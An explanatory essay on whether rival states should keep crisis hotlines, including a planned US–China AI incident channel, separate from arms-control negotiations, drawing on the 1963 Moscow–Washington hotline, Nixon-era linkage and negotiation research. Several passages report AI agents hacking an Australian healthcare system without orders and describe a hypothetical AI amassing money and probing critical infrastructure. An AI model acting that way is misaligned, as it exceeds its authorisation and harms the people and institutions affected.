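# Separating crisis communication channels between rival states from arms-control negotiations

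## What crisis channels and arms-control talks are

A crisis channel is a standing means for rival governments to reach each other quickly about a dangerous event, such as a missile test that looks like an attack or a collision between two warships. Many of the same governments also hold capability negotiations, or talks on limiting what a state may build, train, deploy or buy. Arms control is the main example. Diplomats have argued since at least 1962 over whether to keep crisis channels separate from such talks. The question arose again in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. These are harmful or dangerous events that an AI system causes through malfunction, misuse or unauthorized action, though the two governments have published no agreed definition.

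### Three kinds of channel

A *hotline* directly links leaders, ministries or military commands. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) defines it more narrowly, as a quick link between heads of state. That definition fits the original Moscow–Washington line better than many of its successors. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, lists hotlines between foreign ministries, between defence chiefs and, for India and Pakistan, between the officers who direct military operations. At every level, the sender chooses the words and the tone. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Lyndon Johnson used his messages to reassure, while the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used one of his to warn of a clash that would end in "a grave catastrophe".

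An *incident agreement* works at a lower level, between two armed forces. It sets rules of conduct and the signals to use when their ships or aircraft meet, and officers from both sides usually hold regular reviews where they can raise complaints. According to Miller, one purpose of the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was to let the two navies resolve a mishap themselves before it became a crisis for their governments.

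A *risk-reduction centre* is an office, staffed around the clock, that sends and receives notifications. A *notification* is a message in an agreed format that reports a planned or unplanned event, such as a missile test or an accident, to the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open two of these offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet (now Russian) defence ministry. Most of what their duty officers handle is routine and need not reach heads of state.

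### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to communicate through embassies, cables and radio. *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) answers a letter that Kennedy had written the day before. A messenger brought Khrushchev's reply to the US embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, and the embassy's cable with the translation is marked 7 p.m. Kennedy's advisers at the White House were still trying to work out the next day which of Moscow's messages was older.

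On 28 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy replied to a Soviet broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The White House released his reply publicly about half an hour before the State Department cabled it to Moscow. *Time* magazine put the slowest exchanges of the crisis at seven hours, while Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* says they took up to twelve.

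The idea of a direct line was older than the crisis, and Miller dates the first, unsuccessful proposal to 1958 at the latest. In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government in the outline of a disarmament treaty that it submitted to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a standing conference in Geneva. In July the Soviet Union added a similar measure to its own draft treaty on general and complete disarmament. According to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet measures "were not separable from the rest of the Soviet program", so a government could not accept the link without also accepting the disarmament plan.

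After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States stopped presenting the direct communications link as part of a single package. Its working paper of 12 December 1962 included the link among several measures against accidental war and argued that governments could adopt them "either as a group or separately". The Soviet delegation accepted the link on 5 April 1963. This surprised American officials, who attributed it to the shock of the missile crisis. Four days later the two chief delegates, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, met privately to begin working out the details. The British hinted that they would like to join, but according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*, American officials had little enthusiasm for this because France and others would then ask for the same and the hot line could turn into a "hot network".

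Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the short *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) on 20 June, eleven weeks after the Soviet acceptance. It requires each government to look after the equipment on its own territory, keep the link working continuously and deliver any incoming message promptly to its head of government. It also specifies a telegraph circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, four sets of teleprinter equipment in each direction, and a formula for dividing the rental costs. Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in English. Neither government promised anything about its weapons, and the text has no expiry date or withdrawal clause. Nor does it list the emergencies that would justify a message, because the Americans had argued in December that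 specifying them all in advance was neither necessary nor desirable.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which went into service on 30 August 1963, was a telex that sent written messages, according to DW, not a red telephone. When the Soviets accepted the hotline, Time reported that Kennedy preferred a teletype because he feared that a few heated words over a phone might lead to war. The red phone comes from film and television. The president breaks terrible news over one in the black-and-white film *Fail-Safe*, and the *Batman* television series had its own. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* describes a phone with no dial at the Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta, with a sign presenting it as the hotline to the Kremlin. The two presidents also have a voice line, which Electrospaces traces to a separate agreement of June 1990. They can use it for routine matters, usually by appointment.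 The hotline itself moved from teletype to fax in the 1980s and to email in 2008, and it has always been a written channel.

### What a capability negotiation asks for

While the delegates in Geneva were agreeing on the hotline, they made almost no progress on anything else. Their draft report of April 1963 recorded none on a nuclear test ban, general disarmament or the secondary measures connected with it, and Tsarapkin called the hotline the only positive achievement of the year-old conference.

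Governments use a hotline to exchange messages, while in arms-control talks each agrees to give up something it could otherwise build or test, on the understanding that its rival will do the same. A state that cheats may end up with a weapon that the honest state lacks, so each wants to verify the other's conduct. But verification lets foreigners look at things that soldiers prefer to hide. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) write in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that states are reluctant to join security agreements that demand much transparency about their capabilities, and are even less likely to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will too.

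The main difficulty in the test-ban talks was underground testing, because an underground explosion can be mistaken for a small earthquake. Washington and London wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. In a joint statement sent to Moscow in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962), they called international inspection inside the Soviet Union "a point of cardinal importance". Soviet negotiators had rejected such inspection. A year later the dispute had narrowed to the number of visits per year, but it was no easier to settle. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1963), the Czechoslovak delegate, Kurka, insisted that the number was a purely political choice. Western delegations maintained that they had based theirs on seismology.

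Kurka was arguing for his own side, but he had found good support in statements from Washington. Senator Hubert Humphrey had told the Senate that even one secret test would be risky for the Soviets and that a series would be extremely hard to hide. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said that the American ability to detect violations was "better than can be revealed". As Rusk's remark suggests, a government arguing about how much inspection is enough has to show how much it can already detect, which it may want to keep secret. The hotline's designers had an easier job because they enciphered messages with one-time key tapes, which the embassies delivered, so neither country had to show the other its more sensitive codes.

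Arms-control talks take time. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow accepted on-site inspection in principle in June 1957, without naming a number, and the test ban talks opened in October 1958. The Paris summit on disarmament collapsed in May 1960 over the U-2 affair, in which Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. In mid-April 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan were still writing to Khrushchev about the prospects of a treaty (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). The American, British and Soviet governments signed one that August, nearly five years after the talks began. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the part that had called for inspectors on Soviet soil.

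Comparing the hotline's eleven weeks of negotiation with the test ban's five years somewhat overstates how much easier the hotline was to agree on. The proposed link had also made no progress between 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis, and fear from that crisis probably sped up both agreements. Still, the test-ban delegates had a dispute about cheating that the hotline delegates did not have.

The first hotline agreement, in 1963, was free-standing, but its American sponsors saw it as part of arms control. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy (1963) called the link "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament" and hoped that more encompassing measures would follow. Stelle later described the hotline and the test-ban treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament as the first breakthroughs in a single area of negotiation.

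### Four dimensions of separation

*Separation* means keeping a crisis channel's agenda, staff, legal text and survival independent of negotiations over military capabilities and of other disputes. A government can separate some of these without separating the others.

Separation is easiest to check in the legal text. The channel either has its own agreement, as the 1963 hotline does, or is one article in a larger agreement, as it would have been under the Soviet draft of 1962.

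Crisis channels and arms-control talks can also be separated by staff and institution, meaning who negotiates the channel and who runs it. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to update the hotline to use satellites. According to the history published with the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984), a special working group of the delegations to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) negotiated the update, so by this measure it was hardly separate from arms control.

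The agenda is what the two sides may send or discuss. In their December 1962 paper, the Americans wanted a narrow agenda for the link, with its use generally reserved for emergencies. The risk-reduction centres have a broad agenda because their staff also transmit the notifications that various arms-control treaties require.

Crisis channels also differ in what would lead a government to stop answering. Miller reports that the Moscow–Washington hotline has operated continuously since 1963, whatever the state of relations, whereas the line between the two Koreas is interrupted in periods of tension.

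Real channels tend to be separate from arms control in some respects but not others. SALT negotiators were behind the 1971 update, but the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister signed it as its own agreement, so it did not depend legally on any arms treaty. The risk-reduction centres have the opposite profile. Their early advocates, Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, wanted "autonomous institutional arrangements", and the two governments did create dedicated offices, but much of the offices' work now comes from treaties. If a treaty lapses, the notifications under it can lapse too, even if the offices are still staffed. A separate agreement also gives no protection on the fourth dimension, because either government can still choose not to answer.

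### Linkage before and after a channel opens

*Linkage* means making progress or continuation on one issue depend on conduct or concessions on another. It can occur without a crisis channel. Britain and the United States, for example, insisted that a test ban be part of a complete disarmament pact until they dropped the demand in March 1959. *Hostage-taking* is a harsher form in which a government suspends an existing channel, or threatens to, in order to punish the other side or win a concession elsewhere. China might, for instance, suspend an AI incident channel in response to new export controls, the national rules on selling technology abroad that the United States uses to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips. Whether such a threat works depends on *leverage*, the ability to obtain a concession because the other side would lose more by refusing.

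The timing of linkage matters. Linkage at the founding means that a government will not open a channel until it gets something else, as with the Soviet package of July 1962. The parties then forgo a channel they have never had. There is little evidence that the Soviet package was to blame for the lack of a hotline during the crisis that October. The American proposal of April 1962 was also part of a disarmament treaty, and Washington offered the link separately only after the crisis. An offer without conditions does not guarantee a quick answer either. In March 1971 John Holdridge of the National Security Council staff advised Henry Kissinger that China could easily accept a hotline "without encumbering it with extraneous political conditions". The two countries agreed on one in April 1998.

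When a government ties a working crisis channel to arms-control talks and then suspends it, it removes a channel that officers have built procedures around and that leaders may have counted on in their planning. The dispute that prompts the suspension may also make an accident more likely, and the government that cuts the line loses the use of it too.

A government can practise one sort of linkage without the other. It can demand major concessions before agreeing to open a channel and then never interrupt it, or it can agree without conditions and cut the channel in the first serious dispute. An argument against holding an existing channel hostage therefore does not by itself rule out bargaining over whether to open one.

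Analysts disagree about whether rival governments should set up crisis channels separately from arms-control negotiations and keep them separate afterwards. Some favor separation because a channel is most valuable when all other talks have broken down. Others would tie the channel to wider talks because they think governments are more likely to maintain it as part of a broader bargain and can use access to it to win concessions. Still others object to a standalone channel because leaders who feel protected by it may take larger risks or treat it as a reason to delay limits on weapons.

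## The case for keeping the channel separate

Rivals who agree on almost nothing can still both want to avoid a war that neither chose, and advocates of separation start from this shared interest. They add that governments most need to reach each other when relations are at their worst, that a crisis moves faster than any negotiation, and that one side can usually warn the other without giving up a military advantage. If they are right, a crisis channel should not depend on the state of other disputes, because those disputes would tend to close it when an accident was most dangerous.

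### From a shared danger to an independent line

Few people dispute that rival states share an interest in avoiding accidental war. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the United States and China presumably both want to win the AI race, but neither would want to stumble into a war set off by an AI system. In the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, a false AI-generated intelligence report may have nearly "started a war" between them.

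Distrust makes an ambiguous event more dangerous. As Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) recounts, the Australian government disclosed in September that AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI had hacked its healthcare system in June. OpenAI did not discover the breach until August. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a think tank, asked what would happen if an American agent did the same to a Chinese website, or the reverse. Each government would need a way to convince the other that the agents had acted on their own. Xiao Qian, an academic at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought the danger would grow as trust fell, because nobody would know whether a model had gone wrong or someone had ordered the attack.

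A channel that works nine days out of ten gives much less than ninety per cent protection if it fails when the two governments have stopped speaking over something else, because that is when an accident is most likely to look like an attack. Even a reliable channel would hardly have let Washington send an early warning in the Australian case, because OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agents had done. In a similar incident with China, the channel might be useful mainly for answering an accusation.

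The line should also be free of conditions because a crisis may require a fast response. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hypothetical in which an advanced AI system in a third country starts amassing money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing "may have only minutes" to respond together, while arms-control talks can take years. If officials must first find out whether a dispute over chips has closed the line, they will lose some of those minutes.

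Some existing arrangements are fast because they bypass diplomats. In an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*, Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described a US–China space hotline that lets an American operations centre warn its Chinese counterparts of an imminent satellite collision without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. Zhao also thought that China probably assigns urgent messages and peacetime talks to different offices, though it publishes little about this.

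Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the security risk of cooperating on AI safety depends on the area of cooperation. Advocates of separation consider incident warnings a low-risk area. They have support from R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes signing any enforceable limit on American AI but lists crisis management channels among the goals that would not constrain American development.

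A government that warns its rival about an escaped AI agent still reveals a little about what the agent can do and how the safeguards failed. But, as with the hotline of 1963, it can leave out the technical details, and it does not have to admit inspectors or stop building anything.

### Sullivan's offer of June 2023

The Biden administration applied much of this reasoning to nuclear weapons. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, delivered on 2 June 2023, Sullivan (2023) offered Russia and China nuclear arms control talks "without preconditions". Russia was then fighting in Ukraine, and a few months earlier Vladimir Putin had suspended its implementation of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Sullivan said the United States was ready to discuss nuclear risks, and what should replace New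 START after 2026, "rather than waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences".

Sullivan based the offer on his reading of the Cold War. He argued that after the test-ban treaty of 1963, adversaries learned to "compartmentalize" strategic stability, handling the risk of nuclear war separately even when they could cooperate on little else. They chose transparency especially in tense periods, because the stakes were so high. Sullivan called this habit the "bedrock of nuclear security" and complained that China had not yet shown any willingness to adopt it.

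Sullivan added that "without preconditions" did not mean "without accountability". The day before the speech, the United States had stopped sending Russia the day-to-day notifications that New START required. He presented this as a reversible response to Russian violations, meant to stop Moscow from benefiting from a treaty it refused to obey. But Washington would continue to notify Russia in advance of ballistic missile launches and major strategic exercises under older agreements.

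The administration withheld detailed data about nuclear forces but kept sending notice of missile tests. Sullivan explained the first decision by reciprocity and did not give a separate reason for the second, but the distinction fits the argument for separation well. Each side gives data about its forces in exchange for the other's. Notice of a missile test also protects the sender, who does not want the other side to mistake the test for an attack.

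The speech gives weaker support for separating crisis channels from arms control itself. Sullivan wanted to shield nuclear diplomacy as a whole, including limits on weapons, from the war in Ukraine and other disputes, but he treated crisis channels and other nuclear measures together. He proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council formalize a system of missile launch notifications. He hoped this small step would build momentum towards others, including crisis communications channels among the five capitals, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and openness about nuclear doctrine and budgets. His position shows that someone can want a channel to survive every other dispute and still hope it leads to arms control.

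Kremlin spokesman Dmitri Peskov called the remarks "important and positive" three days later, according to the Arms Control Association, although Russia went on to refuse the offer.

### Talks on AI that are "not a negotiation"

In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. That July, the Brookings Institution published *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, in which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) set out how to keep the dialogue separate from bargaining. They want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly and compare how they assess AI models and make them safer. "The dialogue is not a negotiation at all," they write, and the two sides would not trade concessions.

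The agenda would be short and might cover models that help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models whose defective code or mistaken advice could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. The experts would discuss how to test for these dangers before a company releases a model, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They could also compare ways of keeping a model inside a safe environment. In an earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander gave an economic reason for Americans to care about China's safety. They cited two academics, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who had pointed out that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing could disrupt the world about as badly as the COVID pandemic did.

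Other analysts want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the two governments could build a crisis management mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious for the next phase. They think red lines might come later, after the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Their own plan has no full crisis channel, but it suggests that the two sides might commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens. They therefore mainly argue for keeping technical talks separate from bargaining, and their argument applies to a crisis channel by extension.

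The proposal would exclude export controls from the safety talks. Members of Congress who want tighter limits on chip sales to China can then support the talks without weakening their position. McGuire, who also wants tighter controls, agrees that the talks should not cover them. The rule would bind Washington as well as Beijing. The United States should not offer chips in return for Chinese restraint, and it should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models, which is the purpose of the export controls.

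Policy on open models, which anyone can download and modify, would also stay out of the channel. Nearly all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as a disguised attempt to make China less competitive. Washington would also be asking for restrictions it does not ask of its own companies, since the Trump administration encourages open models. The experts could still discuss the technical problem of keeping a developer's safeguards in place after users modify a model.

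The last excluded subject is Chinese access to American models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. It shared Mythos with a group of organizations so they could protect their systems. The group has since grown to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they agree with Triolo that the idea is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

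This exclusion is probably the biggest drawback of their plan. If the Americans invite Chinese officials to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks, those officials may well think that the tool for finding the flaws is the most practical thing to talk about. Separation keeps the talks away from subjects that could wreck them, including some that a participant cares about most.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want a say in who attends. A narrow agenda does little good if the participants are there to discuss something else. In Geneva in May 2024, American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

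Their model for reaching understandings without a bargain is November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader adopted the policy in return for the other's agreement, and on their account the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But Sullivan writes in a later op-ed, published in Mint as *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so an agreement with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Other disputes therefore affected the talks even though neither side was asking for concessions.

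### Safety steps in parallel

MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who set it out at length nine days after their article appeared. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls for each government to make its AI safer because its own national security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". In a bargain, each government is free to break its promise if the other does, but under parallel action the United States still has its original reason to run a safety test if China skips one.

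Sheehan thinks talking would still help by making both countries' systems safer and letting each government see what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to build the most powerful system first, and they may hurry to keep up. He would share methods selectively, because learning to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. If direct technical exchanges were too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

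None of this requires trust. American officials cannot simply believe their Chinese counterparts when they say that they take a risk "very seriously", but Sheehan argues that they can often tell over the course of a dialogue whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. This helps the Americans estimate what China might do, though it does not guarantee that China will act.

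Sheehan bluntly opposes trading safety for chips. He argues that the safety problem keeps changing, and that a government working on it half-heartedly, as a concession to someone else, will not make progress. If Chinese officials want only looser export controls, he says, "we should walk away". His case for separation therefore depends on the other side coming to discuss safety.

He calls the approach modest and accepts that it may not be enough. It suits steps worth taking even if the rival does not, such as testing whether a model can help with bioweapons. A government may be much less willing to hold back a powerful new model while its rival releases one, and parallel action gives it no assurance that the rival will wait. Crisis channels fall in between, because a government can send a warning on its own but cannot make the other side answer.

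### A habit of talking before the first crisis

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, wants Washington and Beijing to get used to talking before an emergency. As the September 2026 summit ended with plans for an incident line but no formal AI agreement, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued that the two governments need "a habit of talking".

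In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find that the United States and China can sustain a dialogue on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. Their precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They want the two countries to set up a similar standing dialogue on AI now, because a crisis would be a bad time to start one.

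Regular contact could help governments assess each other's claims about intent, which a phone line alone does not do. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that in 2015 the United States and China promised not to support cyber theft "with the intent" of giving their companies a commercial advantage. The promise was short-lived and unenforceable, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A message that an AI agent acted without orders is also a claim about intent, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Officials who have spent a year hearing how the other side tests and contains its agents will at least be able to compare the message with what they have heard.

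IST has also begun unofficial preparatory work. In April 2026 its chief trust officer, Steven Kelly, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing with two colleagues from other organizations to discuss loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too capable and autonomous for people to oversee reliably. Kelly presented a method from intelligence work for spotting warning signs before a crisis. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) later wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that common cause on such risks "is not a concession". Karson Elmgren, who was on the trip, also co-wrote the proposal for a standing dialogue. The advocates are a fairly small group, so their agreement should not be given too much weight.

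### Do both sides value the channel?

The argument is weakest where it assumes that both governments want the channel enough to use it. Sullivan complained in 2023 that China would not notify the United States of missile launches. During the spy balloon incident that year, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on the two countries' crisis line, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat.

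Zhao told Mishra that China has long seen crisis prevention and crisis management as useful subjects, though it is much more reluctant about other nuclear matters. Yet it has not been especially keen to accept specific measures. He attributes much of this hesitation to a disagreement with Western countries about which military behaviour is risky.

The United States and China also disagree about which dangers of AI matter. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that Chinese policymakers worry less about machines escaping human control than about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that harm children and anything that might set off a mass movement against the Communist Party. Chinese companies believe AI is still a long way from rapidly improving itself. A channel that Americans designed around their own fears might not seem very important in Beijing.

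Advocates reply that China's resistance to particular procedures does not mean it is indifferent. When Beijing is truly worried about escalation, Zhao says, it usually prefers to communicate privately and directly with the other side. In the early 1970s, before it had a direct channel to Washington, it sent messages through Pakistan and Romania. Sullivan noted in his speech that China has a missile launch notification agreement with Russia, so it does not object to notifications in principle. Still, an agreement with a friendly government is weak evidence of how China would treat one with the United States.

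They can point to some recent movement on AI. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argued that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided". Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for such risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, particularly in cybersecurity. According to Channel 4 News, the Chinese consider a notification system for AI incidents much more important than American warnings of human extinction, which they regard as self-serving and an attempt to hold China back.

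If that is right, separation makes the premise stronger. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals for a grand deal on AI limits as a covert way to contain its rise. Beijing would then be suspicious of an incident channel included in such a deal, while a separate channel would offer China the part it seems to want.

The two governments also do not have to value the channel equally. In Zilan Qian's example, the government whose agents have broken into the other's systems has an urgent reason to call, and either government could be in that position. Even silence can be informative. War on the Rocks suggests that when a state does not behave as such measures have led others to expect, the change may serve as an early warning.

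This is a better explanation of why one government would call than of why the other would answer. In the balloon incident, the Americans had a reason to call, but the Chinese minister did not take the call. Zhao suggests agreeing first on general principles, such as that AI must never authorize the use of nuclear weapons, because this would give Chinese officials an incentive to work on the operational details. The experience of 2024 suggests that agreeing on even one such principle can take more than a year.

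## The case for tying the channel to wider talks

Sullivan praised Cold War governments for handling nuclear danger apart from their other quarrels. Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, distrusted that approach. He thought a rival had little reason to behave better elsewhere if it could have arms talks regardless. Scholars of negotiation have since defended linkage more generally, arguing that states can sometimes agree on a package when they could not agree on its parts separately. Russian and Chinese officials argue that it makes little sense to discuss accidents while ignoring the conduct that makes them likely.

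### What Nixon and Kissinger linked

Two weeks after his inauguration, Nixon sent identical letters to his secretaries of defence and state, published in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. Lyndon Johnson's administration had sought agreements with Moscow wherever interests overlapped and tried to insulate them from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon accepted that this might be sound for practical matters such as cultural or scientific exchanges. But he believed that "the great issues are fundamentally interrelated", and on those he wanted political and military questions to advance together.

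His main example was the proposed talks on strategic weapons. Their start date would depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris talks on Vietnam. Nixon wanted to be free to delay them for longer than his officials needed for their technical review. He also wanted to keep open, at least in public, the possibility that there would be no talks at all.

Nixon feared that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" for its behaviour elsewhere. Disarmament talks had followed the Soviet invasion of Hungary within nine months, and they failed. In 1968 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, went to tell President Johnson about the invasion of Czechoslovakia. He had got the appointment quickly because Johnson thought he was coming to set the date of a summit.

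Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave reporters a longer version on 6 February. In the 1950s, he said, people believed that a political settlement had to come before an arms settlement. An arms control school, to which he had belonged, then reacted by treating the arms race as almost independent of politics. About ten years of negotiation had produced some successes, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but weapons and tension had both increased. Kissinger could think of many incidents in the previous twenty years in which political relations had raised the danger of war, but hardly any in which the balance of arms had. He said Nixon was asking for enough political movement to show good faith, well short of a final settlement.

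It was never quite clear how strict the policy was. Nixon told congressional leaders on 19 February that progress in one field was not "a condition" of progress in the other, and he said much the same to Charles de Gaulle in Paris nine days later. But around the turn of the year Kissinger had told a Soviet contact, Boris Sedov, that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed to arms talks. After Dobrynin called on Nixon on 17 February, an American official named Toon judged that the Soviets were "uneasy" about what linkage meant, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He thought they might suspect Nixon of planning to make arms control wait for progress on Germany, as Eisenhower had. The strategic arms talks opened that November, while the wars and disputes Nixon had named were still unsettled.

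Neither the letter nor the briefing mentions the hotline. Nixon's distinction does not settle where it would belong, since a hotline is a practical matter that concerns the most crucial issue of all. His administration's actions are a better guide. It set up a confidential channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin in early 1969, while it was still holding back on arms talks, and two years later it agreed to modernize the hotline. Nixon and Kissinger are therefore a precedent for linking arms control to politics, but a poor one for making a crisis channel conditional. Kissinger's reasoning, however, could also apply to a hotline. He worried about arrangements that let the two sides intensify a political conflict while keeping it managed, and a good hotline might do that.

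### Why a package can win agreement when its parts cannot

Negotiators can change the list of issues, though they often treat it as fixed. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines what happens when they add or subtract issues. Adding an issue can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let a powerful party make a one-sided gain.

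Invented numbers can illustrate how the first effect might help a crisis channel. Suppose a naval hotline would be a gain of 5 points for Washington and a loss of 2 for Beijing, because Chinese officers think it would make patrolling near their coast less risky for the Americans. A cut in those patrols would be a gain of 6 for Beijing and a loss of 3 for Washington. Beijing would reject the hotline alone, and Washington would reject the patrol cut alone, but if they agreed to both, Washington would come out 2 points ahead and Beijing 4. If Beijing also insisted on an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, and that was a loss of 10 for Washington, Washington would reject the whole package, including the hotline.

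The package helps only because Beijing dislikes the hotline. If both governments wanted it, they could set it up on its own, and each added issue would be another possible reason for the talks to fail. Much of the dispute between advocates of separation and of linkage therefore depends on whether the more reluctant government sees the channel as a benefit or as a favour to its rival. Sebenius also warns about complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the burden of bargaining over more of them, all of which would count against negotiating a large package quickly.

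Linkage might also help governments keep their promises. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, a theoretical paper, argues that a single grand agreement lets governments reallocate "slack enforcement power" from one issue to another. If two rivals value a hotline highly, they may have more than enough reason to keep it running. In a joint agreement, the fear of losing it could also discourage them from cheating on weapons limits. The paper finds that linkage helps when the issues are separable and helps more when they are substitutes, but does harm when they are complements, meaning each is worth more alongside the other. It may then be better to delegate the issues to different national agencies.

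A hotline and weapons limits are arguably partial substitutes, since each offers some protection against war when the other is missing. That would favour linking them, so that a government that violates the limits risks losing both. But this threat deters cheating only if each government believes the other really would give up the hotline after a violation. Cheating, or a mistaken accusation of it, would then cut off the hotline at a time when both sides needed it.

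Good evidence on whether linkage works is scarce, partly because historians and databases cover treaties more fully than failed talks. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, tried to correct this for European military alliances by searching diplomatic histories for failed negotiations and adding them to a database of alliances that states had formed. The combined data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 ended in agreement. Negotiators offered trade or aid as part of the deal in only 20 of the 308. In one such case, in 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused Britain's request to open those colonies to trade.

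Poast compared negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, matching them on factors such as the size of the participants' armed forces and whether they shared borders. He found that a trade offer raised the chance of agreement in 1860–1945, by 36 percentage points according to his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. The histories may omit some offers made in talks that collapsed, and when he allowed for this, the increase was at most 23 points. In 1815–1859, a trade offer seemed to lower the chance of agreement by 51 points, which he attributes to European governments not yet valuing free trade agreements very highly. He urges caution about this result because the sample is small, but the 1860–1945 result also rests on few trade offers, since the whole dataset contains only twelve.

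The dissertation also tests whether linked agreements last, using buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals and are unusually likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those with other alliance arrangements, and their allies took advantage of them less often. This is some evidence against the view that adding issues makes an agreement fragile. But governments may add trade provisions mainly when they already expect an alliance to last, and matching can only partly rule that out.

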